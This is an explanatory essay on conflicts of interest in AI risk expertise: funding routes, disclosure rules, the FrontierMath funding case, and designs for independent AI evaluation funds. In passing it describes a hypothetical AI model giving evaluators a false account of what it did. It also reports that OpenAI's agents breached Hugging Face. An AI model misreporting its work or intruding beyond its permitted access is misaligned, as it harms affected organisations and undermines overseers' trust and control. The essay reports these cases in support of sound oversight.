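# Conflicts of interest in expert opinion on AI risk: disclosure, funding safeguards and adversarial collaboration

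## How funding can bias what experts say about AI risk

Experts on AI risk study how artificial intelligence might cause serious harm, from lost jobs and misinformation to a loss of human control over AI systems. Governments, journalists and the public rely on these experts because few outsiders can check their claims. Many of the experts depend financially on someone with a stake in their conclusions. Some work for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models. Others are funded by grants from philanthropies whose donors hold shares in such companies or have firm views about the danger.

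It is hard for researchers to avoid depending on technology companies. These companies control the data that researchers need to judge their products and have long been a major source of money for that research, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. People who want to fix the problem disagree about whether to tell readers who funded the research, change who funds it, or have opponents test their claims together. Which of these makes sense depends on how money affects opinion, which can happen in more than one way.

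### What a conflict of interest is

In 1993 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to sway professional judgment about a primary one, such as the validity of research (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on this definition in *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of its 2009 report. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work, which for an expert on AI risk is to assess the risk accurately and report it honestly. Secondary interests include income, career advancement, recognition and favours to friends, most of which are legitimate. Rules focus on money because it is easier to count than the others, though the committee did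 not consider it more corrupting.

Under this definition, a conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could influence a professional's judgment, whether or not it does. Saying that someone has one is, in the committee's words, "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". An expert who says money would never affect their views can therefore still have a conflict. Outsiders cannot inspect the expert's motives, and the expert may not know them either, because influence can be unconscious. Even small gifts may have an effect.

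A better reply is "judge my results and ignore my income". The committee answered that many people who rely on expert judgment cannot assess it, and that others may be able to only after the harm is done. This applies especially to AI risk, where an expert may be forecasting an event that has never happened.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, measures by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. A payment matters more the larger it is relative to the usual income in the profession, and a seat on a company's board matters more than a single grant. Undue influence is more likely where the professional has wide discretion and nobody independent reviews the work. Someone estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe has wide discretion, unlike a laboratory technician following a fixed protocol.

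### Three routes from money to opinion

**A conflict of interest can bias an expert's judgment without the expert noticing.** Suppose that an AI model under test gives a false account of what it did. A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a company's models or reviews its safety claims, must decide whether to call this deception or confusion. Both readings are defensible, but an evaluator who hopes for access to the company's next model has a reason to prefer confusion, and may never notice that preference. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* warns that such unintentional bias can be a more serious threat than deliberate misconduct, because the people affected do not know that their behaviour has changed.

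Funding can bias research through ordinary statistical choices. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared studies of Facebook by its owner, Meta, and its academic partners. In one study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers counted a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect.) A joint study of the 2020 US election used a stricter test, which corrected for the number of comparisons. It found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after correction, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. It would have been significant under the looser threshold, and a statistician could defend either threshold on its own.

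**Funders can bias a field without changing anyone's mind.** When they choose people who already hold certain views or use certain methods, the resulting bias is called a selection effect. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, trace one through the history of heart drugs. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, so some cardiologists thought that suppressing it would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, was wary of it, and his group judged drugs by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth judged them by whether the heartbeat improved, a test that took days or weeks instead of years.

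Drug companies funded Morganroth and others like him, who published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the US drug regulator's advisory panels. When another funded researcher, Robert Winkle, found that the companies' drugs might have deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large randomised trial showed in 1989 that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death, and they are estimated to have killed tens of thousands of people or more. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before the companies funded him.

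Holman and Bruner then simulated the process with 20 scientists whom funding cannot sway. Each repeatedly runs trials of whichever option looks better, sees colleagues' results and updates by Bayes's rule. On average, giving no drug succeeds 50% of the time and giving the drug succeeds 45% of the time, but the rates vary with each scientist's methods. A company pays for extra trials only by scientists whose methods put the drug's success rate above 48%. Newcomers tend to copy the methods of the most productive scientists, so the company's favoured methods spread. Even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made it less likely still. When all the scientists used the same methods, the company could not favour some methods over others, and the effect disappeared.

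Experts on AI risk disagree about methods as well as conclusions, so funders can choose among many views. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls a team that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) set up to examine the beliefs behind its spending. One summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Even if everyone involved were sincere, a philanthropy that came to accept these hypotheses would have reason to back researchers who found them plausible, and a company that rejected them would have reason to hire people who did not.

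**Funding may influence which risks researchers study.** Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five large AI companies and six US universities. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters that arise once people use the products, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial use. Strauss and colleagues point to commercial incentives. But the share for universities was only 6%, so company pay cannot be the whole explanation. Limited access to data may also contribute, since companies hold records of how people use their models that outsiders mostly cannot see.

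When a company doesn't publish its findings, the public learns almost as little as if the research had never been done. Four people told the magazine *Wired* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had grown guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the scope of its economic research team, according to an extract that beSpacific published under the title *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One researcher who left had written to colleagues that the team was turning into the company's advocacy arm, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

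In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) found that about half of 295 social media papers in leading journals had recent ties to industry. Such ties were unusually common in work on how people share misinformation and sparse in work on the dynamics of the platforms. This pattern is consistent with companies steering attention from their products to their users, but the data cannot show that funding caused it.

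### What AI risk experts depend on

Experts' most direct financial ties to AI companies are salaries and shares. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many of its employees will become millionaires but cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Until then, anything they say about AI risk could affect the price of shares they cannot sell. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Giving it away changes who gains from a high share price, but a founder who cares about the recipients still has a reason to want the price to be high.

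Companies also pay outsiders. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers. It also announces a fund that would hold 5% of the company's shares, if stockholders approve, and might make large donations to nonprofits. An economist who takes a company's grant to study AI's effects on workers is studying harm that the company's products may cause.

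For now, philanthropic funding is often more independent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, breached the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI called in two outside groups to investigate. One of them, the nonprofit Redwood Research, had a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Coefficient's money comes overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. TNW expects the next wave of funding to come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, with projections of $37 billion to $40 billion a year for charity of all kinds. The budget for examining AI companies would then rise and fall with the value of those companies.

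Governments also fund experts, and they have AI policies of their own to defend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies but uses a significant amount of free access to their models. That access is a non-cash dependence, which means relying on a company for something other than money, such as model access, free computing, information or a future job.

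Jobs can bias what experts say because the field is small. Carlsmith went from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's chief executive told Semafor that OpenAI's foundation had hired away a colleague (*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants.

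Some researchers now declare such ties in detail. The checklist accompanying *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) covers funding, free computing or model access, past and present jobs, shares, and relatives who work for an AI company. Authors must list these ties whether or not they think the research was affected. The completed checklist includes about $70 of model access, paid for by a Swiss public research grant.

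### Why the bias can run either way

People usually worry that money makes experts too reassuring. Companies are best placed to see what their products do, but Strauss and colleagues argue that these companies have economic and reputational reasons to underplay the dangers. An alarming finding can put off customers or lead to lawsuits and regulation.

Other people and organisations earn more when alarm about AI grows. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends tougher security testing, auditing and standards for AI. It discloses, under the conflict-of-interest rules of the research organisation RAND, that several recommendations could expand the market for services sold by a company called Irregular, and that others could do the same for Watertight AI, which sells ways to oversee AI agents. The recommendations may well be right. A nonprofit that exists to reduce a danger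 is in a similar position, since it would struggle to raise money if the danger proved small.

The same funder can also lead experts to overstate some risks and understate others. Strauss and colleagues found that AI companies' public accounts of risk centre almost entirely on malicious use and leave out harm from ordinary commercial use. Warning about criminals harms a company less than warning about its own product. Readers therefore cannot correct for funding by assuming that every industry expert slightly understates risk and every safety campaigner slightly overstates it.

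### A measured baseline from medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of the effects of sponsorship, because clinical trials usually name their funders and often closely resemble one another. Cochrane's 2017 review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* pooled evidence from 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

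Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report efficacy results that favoured the sponsor's product (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 of every 100 other studies had favourable results, about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers graded the evidence on efficacy results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on harms, and the interval, from 0.64 to 2.93, is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

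The reviewers concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings. Lisa Bero, the senior author, called the evidence definitive in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017). The comparison doesn't justify such a strong claim, because funders were not assigned to studies at random. Companies may pay for trials of drugs they expect to do well, which is one of several explanations that *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* takes from an earlier review. In that case, sponsored trials would have more favourable results even if every one were honest. Another explanation on the list is an unfair comparison, such as using a higher dose of the sponsor's drug than of its rival. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reported a related pattern among 157 trials, in which industry-funded trials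 more often tested the drug against a placebo or no treatment.

Sponsored studies did as well as the others on the standard checks of method, and better at blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). The difference therefore more likely comes from which studies companies fund, what those studies compare and what happens to the results afterwards than from poor technique. Biased interpretation may also play a part, because conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies (ratio 0.83).

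Animal research on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, shows how much a study's results and conclusions can differ. According to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, industry-sponsored studies found smaller benefits than the others. Yet 18 of the 19 industry studies reached conclusions in the drug's favour, compared with 21 of the 28 other studies, though chance could just about explain that difference.

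The Cochrane ratios show that bias towards the sponsor can persist even in medical research, which has far stricter rules on method than AI risk does, and that checking the methods may not reveal it. The ratios do not transfer directly to AI risk, because forecasts and safety reviews rarely share a design or an agreed measure of success.

### Matching remedies to routes

If payment has swayed an expert's judgment, readers who know about it can discount the opinion, or someone without the conflict can take over. Neither step does much when a funder picks researchers for views they already hold. Those researchers can be sincere and disclose every grant, but disclosure doesn't change how they were selected, and a replacement may come from the same funder's list. To address this, someone other than the funder has to choose the researchers.

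Even independent funding can make bias worse. This happened in Holman and Bruner's simulation when an independent funder simply rewarded the most productive scientists, because company money had already raised the output of the scientists that companies favoured. Questions that nobody is studying need a different remedy, because someone must have the money, and often the data, to study them. Opponents who design a study together can catch each other's biased choices, but only on a question that someone has agreed to fund.

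| Remedy | What it does | Route it is meant to block |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Tells the audience about a conflict of interest without removing it | Shaded judgment |
| Recusal | Takes a conflicted person out of a particular decision or assessment | Shaded judgment |
| Firewall | Stops a funder from choosing researchers, setting methods or controlling publication | Selection effect; shaded judgment under pressure from the funder |
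| Pooled fund | Gives money from several payers to a separate body, which decides who receives it | Selection effect; unasked questions, if the body also chooses topics |
| Levy | Makes contributions to a pooled fund compulsory by law | Unasked questions that no payer would fund willingly |
| Adversarial collaboration | Has people with opposing views design a study together and agree in advance what each result would mean | Shaded judgment; selection of one-sided methods |

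## The case for disclosure

Disclosure is easier on researchers than the other remedies, because they keep the money and the audience learns where it came from. In July 2026 two philosophers of science, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, released an open letter urging philosophy journals to require disclosure, in large part because of the growth of AI money in their field. Philosophers on Anthropic's staff wrote the document that guides the behaviour of its Claude models, and technology companies support other philosophers through consulting work, grants and fellowships. O'Connor told the journal *Science* that industry and philosophy had become much more closely connected in the past five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

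### What the philosophers asked for

Under the proposal, authors would declare any interest that could reasonably appear to relate to their research. The list, reproduced in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest*, includes jobs, past affiliations, paid or unpaid consulting, grants, investments, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. Because many philosophers have never filled in a disclosure form, journals would supply a standard checklist and publish the answers with each article. They would also add disclosures to older papers, and correct or retract papers whose authors had left something out.

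In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender base their argument on the history of tobacco. By the mid-twentieth century it was clear that cigarettes caused lung cancer, yet the industry protected its sales for decades by influencing research. Much of this influence broke no academic rules. For example, tobacco companies promoted accurate research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, which drew attention away from cigarettes. O'Connor suggests that a social media company could similarly draw attention away from misinformation by funding philosophical work on whether content moderation violates free speech.

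A reader who checked any one article in such a programme might find nothing wrong, but someone who knew the funders of a few hundred articles could see the pattern. This may be the best argument for disclosure, since it applies even to selection effects. The Cochrane reviewers could compare sponsored drug trials with others only because they knew who had paid for each. Disclosure also lets an independent funder support researchers whom industry has passed over, and lets an editor ask someone without industry ties to assess a paper.

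The tobacco comparison could also justify much stronger measures, such as refusing the money. When a philosopher raised this, Callender replied, "We're just advocating for transparency, not disassociation." He does think cutting ties is right in special cases, including tobacco money in public health. He also pointed to measures in between, such as the University of California's policy, under which accepting tobacco money is allowed but triggers a special review. Victor Kumar, who accepts the case for disclosure in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, still worries that some signatories will want to go further.

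The letter had about 170 signatures when O'Connor and Callender wrote about it. By 12 July it had more than 200, according to *哲学家呼吁学科期刊披露作者行业利益关系* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese site ScienceNet. The signatories included Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian known for her work on industry-funded doubt. Journals have been slower to respond. The Journal of Philosophy had no rule on conflicts of interest in its submission guidelines in January 2026. It replied publicly that its editors would consider the letter before they reopened submissions.

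### The reader's calculation

A simple calculation shows what a reader gains from knowing who paid an expert. Suppose a reader thinks an AI system is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk, and an expert then calls it low-risk. An independent expert would say this with probability 0.8 if the risk were low and 0.3 if it were high. Given 100 systems of each kind, the independent expert would call 80 of the low-risk systems and 30 of the high-risk ones "low risk". Since 80 of those 110 verdicts are right, an independent expert's verdict should raise the reader's belief in low risk from 50% to 73%.

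A conflicted expert is more inclined to reassure, and says "low risk" with probability 0.95 if the risk is low and 0.7 if it is high. That expert would call 165 of the 200 systems low risk and be right about 95 of them, so the verdict should raise a reader's belief that a system is low risk to only 58%.

Without disclosure, the reader can't tell whether an expert has a conflict of interest. If half of all experts are conflicted, the best the reader can do is average the two cases, which gives 64%. This places too much trust in a conflicted expert and too little in an independent one. Honest experts without conflicts therefore also have a reason to want disclosure.

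| Who gives the verdict | Belief in low risk after "low risk" | Belief in low risk after "high risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 73% | 22% |
| Expert with a reason to reassure | 58% | 14% |
| Undisclosed: equally likely to be either of these | 64% | 20% |
| Expert with an equally strong reason to alarm | 86% | 42% |

A conflicted expert's opinion can be more informative than an independent expert's when it goes against the conflicted expert's interest. If an expert with a reason to reassure calls the system dangerous, a reader's belief that the risk is low should fall to 14%, compared with 22% after the same warning from an independent expert. The last row of the table reverses the conflicted expert's figures to describe someone whose income depends on alarm. Reassurance from that person is very informative, and a warning is much less so. A reader who ignored every expert with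 a conflict would lose this information.

Disclosure lets the reader choose the right row, but not work out what its numbers should be. The figures here are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI risk. The reader also has to work out in which direction a payment biases the expert. The calculation assumes that disclosure doesn't change the advice, but in some experiments advisers who disclosed a conflict gave worse advice.

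### How many ties go unreported

The method fails if authors leave out their ties. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Bak-Coleman and colleagues, including O'Connor, who studied 295 papers on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They searched public records for any year in which one of the papers' 1,210 authors had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from one of them, or collaborated with its employees. They checked every job and funding tie by hand against a second source. A paper counted as having a disclosable tie if at least one author had a connection recent enough to fall within the journal's reporting period.

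By this measure, 49% of the papers had a disclosable tie (95% credible range 43% to 55%), but only 20% showed any link to industry, even counting authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

If AI risk research had the same rate of false declarations and the probabilities above were right, a reader who saw "no competing interests" under a reassuring paper should move to a belief of 65%. That is barely higher than the 64% that would be right without a declaration.

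The disclosure gap extended to editors and peer reviewers. Editors with recent industry ties handled 35% of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles mentioned those ties. Among the 82 peer reviewers who had allowed the journals to name them, about 30% had ties recent enough to declare. These reviewers may have told the editors privately.

These figures could be too high or too low. The definition of a tie is broad. Past collaboration was the most common kind, and a tie to Google counted even if the paper was about Facebook, so some authors could reasonably have thought that such a connection needed no mention. But public records miss shares, consulting, board seats and unrestricted gifts. The researchers checked editors' CVs and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. They therefore regard their estimate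 of industry influence as a lower bound. They have not released the data, because it would identify individuals, so outsiders cannot easily recheck the ties. The results may not hold for less prominent journals.

Most of the omissions were probably made in good faith. In their earlier paper on industry influence, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe authors who named a company as a funder and declared no competing interests in the same article. They guess that researchers often consider their ties irrelevant to their work. If so, a rule that leaves authors to decide what is relevant will miss many of the ties that matter.

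### How a disclosure rule works

*Philosophy of Science* was one of the philosophy journals that already had a disclosure rule before the letter. Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics* requires the journal's authors to declare all restricted research funding, meaning money whose source limits how they may spend it, whether or not it paid for the paper in question. Authors therefore don't have to judge whether that funding is relevant. They must also declare any unrestricted money and personal or professional relationships that someone could reasonably think relevant, and are advised to include anything doubtful.

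The rule on restricted funding covers the previous 36 months. *Nature* also uses three years, while *PNAS* uses four and *Science* five. An AI company's grant that ended four and a half years ago would therefore count only at *Science*. A longer period covers more old ties, but authors have to search further back in their records.

There is no minimum value for disclosure, so small grants count as well as large ones. This avoids an argument over how much money it takes to influence someone, but readers may struggle to pick out the serious conflicts in a long list. Stating the amounts would help them.

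Editors see the declaration during review, but anonymous reviewers do not. The journal then publishes it, except for items that the author and editor agree are irrelevant. At JESP, another philosophy journal, authors name their funders only after acceptance, because a funder's name could reveal who wrote the paper (*Publication Ethics and Policies*). This protects anonymous review, but nobody judging the paper can take the funding into account.

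Checking disclosures is the weakest step. *Philosophy of Science* relies on authors to be honest and on anyone who suspects an omission to tell an editor. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving does more, and says its legal team reviews each staff member's disclosure and recommends a response, which can be telling the other people who approve the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or recusal. This would be harder for a journal, which has thousands of authors and no access to their finances. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that journals audit past papers and share a database of conflicts, which would also protect authors from honest mistakes.

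The *Philosophy of Science* policy sets no specific penalty for an omission. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest mandatory retraction for authors and, for reviewers, removal from the reviewer pool. Retraction seems too harsh for a forgotten travel grant, since it normally means that readers should not rely on the findings. A published correction would give readers the missing information and still embarrass the author.

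### The objection about scope and burden

Patrick Lin, a philosopher with industry ties, signed the letter but worried about how far disclosure might go. In the discussion beneath O'Connor and Callender's article, he asked whether a free trip to an AI conference would count. He said he could probably never work out who had sponsored all his conference travel over 20 years. He also feared "mission creep", in which governments or members of the public use the information against researchers in ways nobody intended.

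O'Connor answered that the inconvenience of disclosing should not stop the field from exposing attempts to influence it, and that typical policies already cover travel. Lin disputed the claim about travel, pointing out that neither *Science* nor *Nature* mentions travel support in its policy and that California's rules exempt many professors. Callender replied that paid trips were among the drug industry's most famous favours to doctors. He said AI ethics conferences would start to look like a perk if they were lavish, held in Hawaii and open only to people who had never advocated regulation. He offered no fixed boundary and expected each field to keep revising its rules as the drawbacks and benefits change.

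Lin also asked why disclosure should stop at money, since religion and politics can bias research too. O'Connor answered that companies get involved in research to protect dangerous products, and so push it systematically in one direction. Lin thought churches and political parties could do the same. *Science* requires authors to declare personal beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. The question matters for AI risk because some donors have firm views about the danger and no product to sell. Naming the donor at least lets readers look up those views, without requiring every author to publish a list of their own beliefs.

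Careful drafting can reduce most of the burden. With a three-year limit, researchers don't need to reconstruct 20 years of travel. Another commenter, J. P. Loo, suggested a public register that each researcher would keep up to date and cite in every paper. Lin suggested starting with disclosures that the law already requires or that fit a discipline's existing norms. That would achieve little in philosophy, where, according to O'Connor and Callender, such norms barely exist.

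### What AI researchers and evaluators disclose now

Machine learning has gone further than philosophy in its formal disclosure rules. Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, has required authors to declare a paper's funding and any related financial interests outside it. Authors make these declarations in the final version, after the anonymous reviewers have finished. But much of the evidence about AI risk comes from benchmarks, evaluations and official reports that never go through a conference.

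FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI, shows what can go wrong when funding is not disclosed. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had answered 25.2% of the problems correctly, when the previous best was 2.0%. Until then the public had not known that OpenAI funded the benchmark. A contractor complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not been told about the funding even on the day of the announcement. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Some might have refused had they known that OpenAI was paying.

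The Decoder reported that Epoch had signed a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch had made mistakes. A journal's checklist can't help much when a contract forbids researchers from answering it honestly, so researchers who want to be able to disclose have to insist on it before they take the money.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the questions and solutions for all but 50. Epoch was still preparing those 50 when the dispute broke out. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems the company had not seen. Disclosure gave readers a reason to doubt the score, which Epoch could check using the withheld problems.

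Readers can now find the funding more easily. Our World in Data, a website that charts research data, tells visitors that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and that the benchmark tests OpenAI's own models. Epoch AI's *Our funding* page lists donations of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, applies a "reasonable person" test to its risk assessments. It records the full details of any conflicts of interest among the staff involved, and what those people contributed, then asks whether a reasonable outsider who read the record would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Unlike a bare list of funders, the test takes account of how serious a conflict is and what the person did. But METR has to guess the outsider's answer, and it has an interest in guessing no. If it published the details, outsiders could decide for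 themselves how much to trust the assessment.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, quotes METR's test and applies it to funding as well as staff. He examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing of AI models. By his account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support many of the evaluators. He asks whether people would trust a safety evaluator similarly linked to BP and Shell. He acknowledges that some of the donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, but he thinks the arrangement can still weaken public trust.

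In September 2026, the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel after a *Byline Times* investigation into members' indirect ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). An expert could name every direct payer and still omit such ties, so a disclosure rule for AI risk would need to cover who funds those payers.

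## The case for changing who pays

Disclosure doesn't change an evaluator's incentives. Someone who hopes for another contract from an AI company has the same reason to go easy on it after declaring the first one. People who find disclosure too weak for this reason want to stop AI companies from paying evaluators, or at least keep the companies out of the research.

People who argue for changing who pays usually cite Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s, as a warning. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. When signs of fraud appeared, the auditor ignored them rather than upset a valuable client.

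A rule against tying auditors' pay to results does not remove the pressure to report favourably. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues support such a rule in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), but point out that an auditor may still think future work or continued access depends on a favourable report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes giving outside evaluators deep access to AI companies, adds that evaluators may soften their findings if they grow close to a company's staff.

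### Five designs, from weakest to strongest

AI companies largely control what evaluators assess, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public sees, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Each design in the table leaves the companies with less control than the design above it.

| Design | Who sets the question | Who picks the expert | Who pays | Who can block publication |
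|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on income from one client | The company and the evaluator, by contract | The company | The company, up to a set share of the evaluator's income | The company, if the contract allows it |
| Firewall | The company may name a topic, but the researchers choose the methods | Someone independent of the company | The company | Nobody at the company |
| Pooled fund | The fund | The fund | Several companies, voluntarily | The fund, if its rules allow it |
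| Levy | The fund, within the law | The fund | Every company the law covers | The fund, if the law allows it |
| Ban on company money | The evaluator and its donors | The evaluator and its donors | Donors or governments | Donors, if the grant allows it; the company, only through the terms of access |

Capping the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one company makes the evaluator less afraid of losing that company's business, but it leaves the company in control. Brundage and colleagues report that the usual benchmark in other industries is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Few AI evaluators could meet it, because a firm that audited only frontier AI companies would need at least seven clients to stay within 15% and at least ten to stay within 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, though a firm could also lower its percentages by working for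 other kinds of client.

The weak point of a firewall is the next grant. A company that dislikes the findings can stop paying, and the researchers know this.

A pooled fund weakens that threat, because a company can't cut off one evaluator without leaving the fund. A levy also stops companies from leaving. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for substantially more AI auditing. But a legislature has to pass it, and companies can lobby over who runs the fund.

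A ban removes company money entirely, so someone else has to pay. The ranking measures only independence from AI companies, but donors with firm views can also produce a selection effect. Adding more donors would help only if their views differed.

### METR's ban on company money

METR has chosen the strictest design. It refuses money from AI companies and tells donors that it cannot take donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The rule on employees matters because when employees own shares in their company, their donations can come from wealth the company generated. The words "at the direction of" also cover employees who decide where someone else's money goes.

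METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research directions it considers most promising. The rule on METR's website covers companies and their employees, but not foundations and investors who hold AI shares. Bak-Coleman objected to ties of this kind when he criticised the AI Evaluator Forum.

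The ban also doesn't cover free use of the models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access and tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for the use of a model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether an evaluator controls its resources for the funded period and whether the provider can withdraw them at its discretion. Philanthropic grants pass this test, but credits from a provider give the evaluator only partial control. By that standard, METR controls its budget but has only partial control over the model access and tokens it is given.

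Banning company payments also doesn't give evaluators access. Kalkar and colleagues note that most outside evaluations happen because a company either invites the evaluator or pays for the work. An unpaid invitation avoids the financial conflict, but the company can still limit what the evaluator reports.

Other organisations have different rules about whose money they accept. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded the nonprofit AVERI to promote independent audits, and it accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies. "These are people who know where the bodies are buried," he said, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He has a point, since an employee who funds a watchdog is probably not trying to protect the employer. But unlike METR, AVERI has to guess at its donors' motives.

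### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie would let companies pay for evaluations but take away their choice of evaluator. Their model is the German inspection system known as TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and killed someone, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into TÜV, which now checks cars and medical devices.

Under the proposal, leading AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, could provide the first money, and philanthropies could add to it.

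The fund would rotate assessors away from a company after a set period, much as listed companies in the United Kingdom must change auditors. People who work together for years come to like and rely on one another, a problem that rotation addresses but pooling does not. Assessors would also have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie put the top companies' capital spending at between $19 billion and $100 billion each, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Spending has since exceeded that estimate. Fortune reported in October that Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and 0.05% of that is $110 million. Amazon's contribution would be lower, because the total also covers warehouses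 and other spending unrelated to general-purpose AI.

Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit lasting several months would cost $1 million or more. Amazon's maximum contribution alone could pay for about a hundred such audits at $1 million each.

However, the formula could charge the wrong companies. A developer that rents its computing power has much less capital spending than one that builds data centres. Amazon, which rents out computing power, might pay far more than a customer that used it to train a more dangerous model. A charge based on total spending on computing, whether bought or rented, would avoid this.

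A more serious weakness is that the fund would approve evaluation methods as well as assessors, and industry would help write the requirements. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a company misled a whole field by favouring researchers with convenient methods. Industry could have a similar effect by helping to choose the approved methods, even if it picked none of the assessors. Companies could also leave the fund after a harsh report, unless a law made their contributions compulsory.

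### Rules for auditors that companies pay

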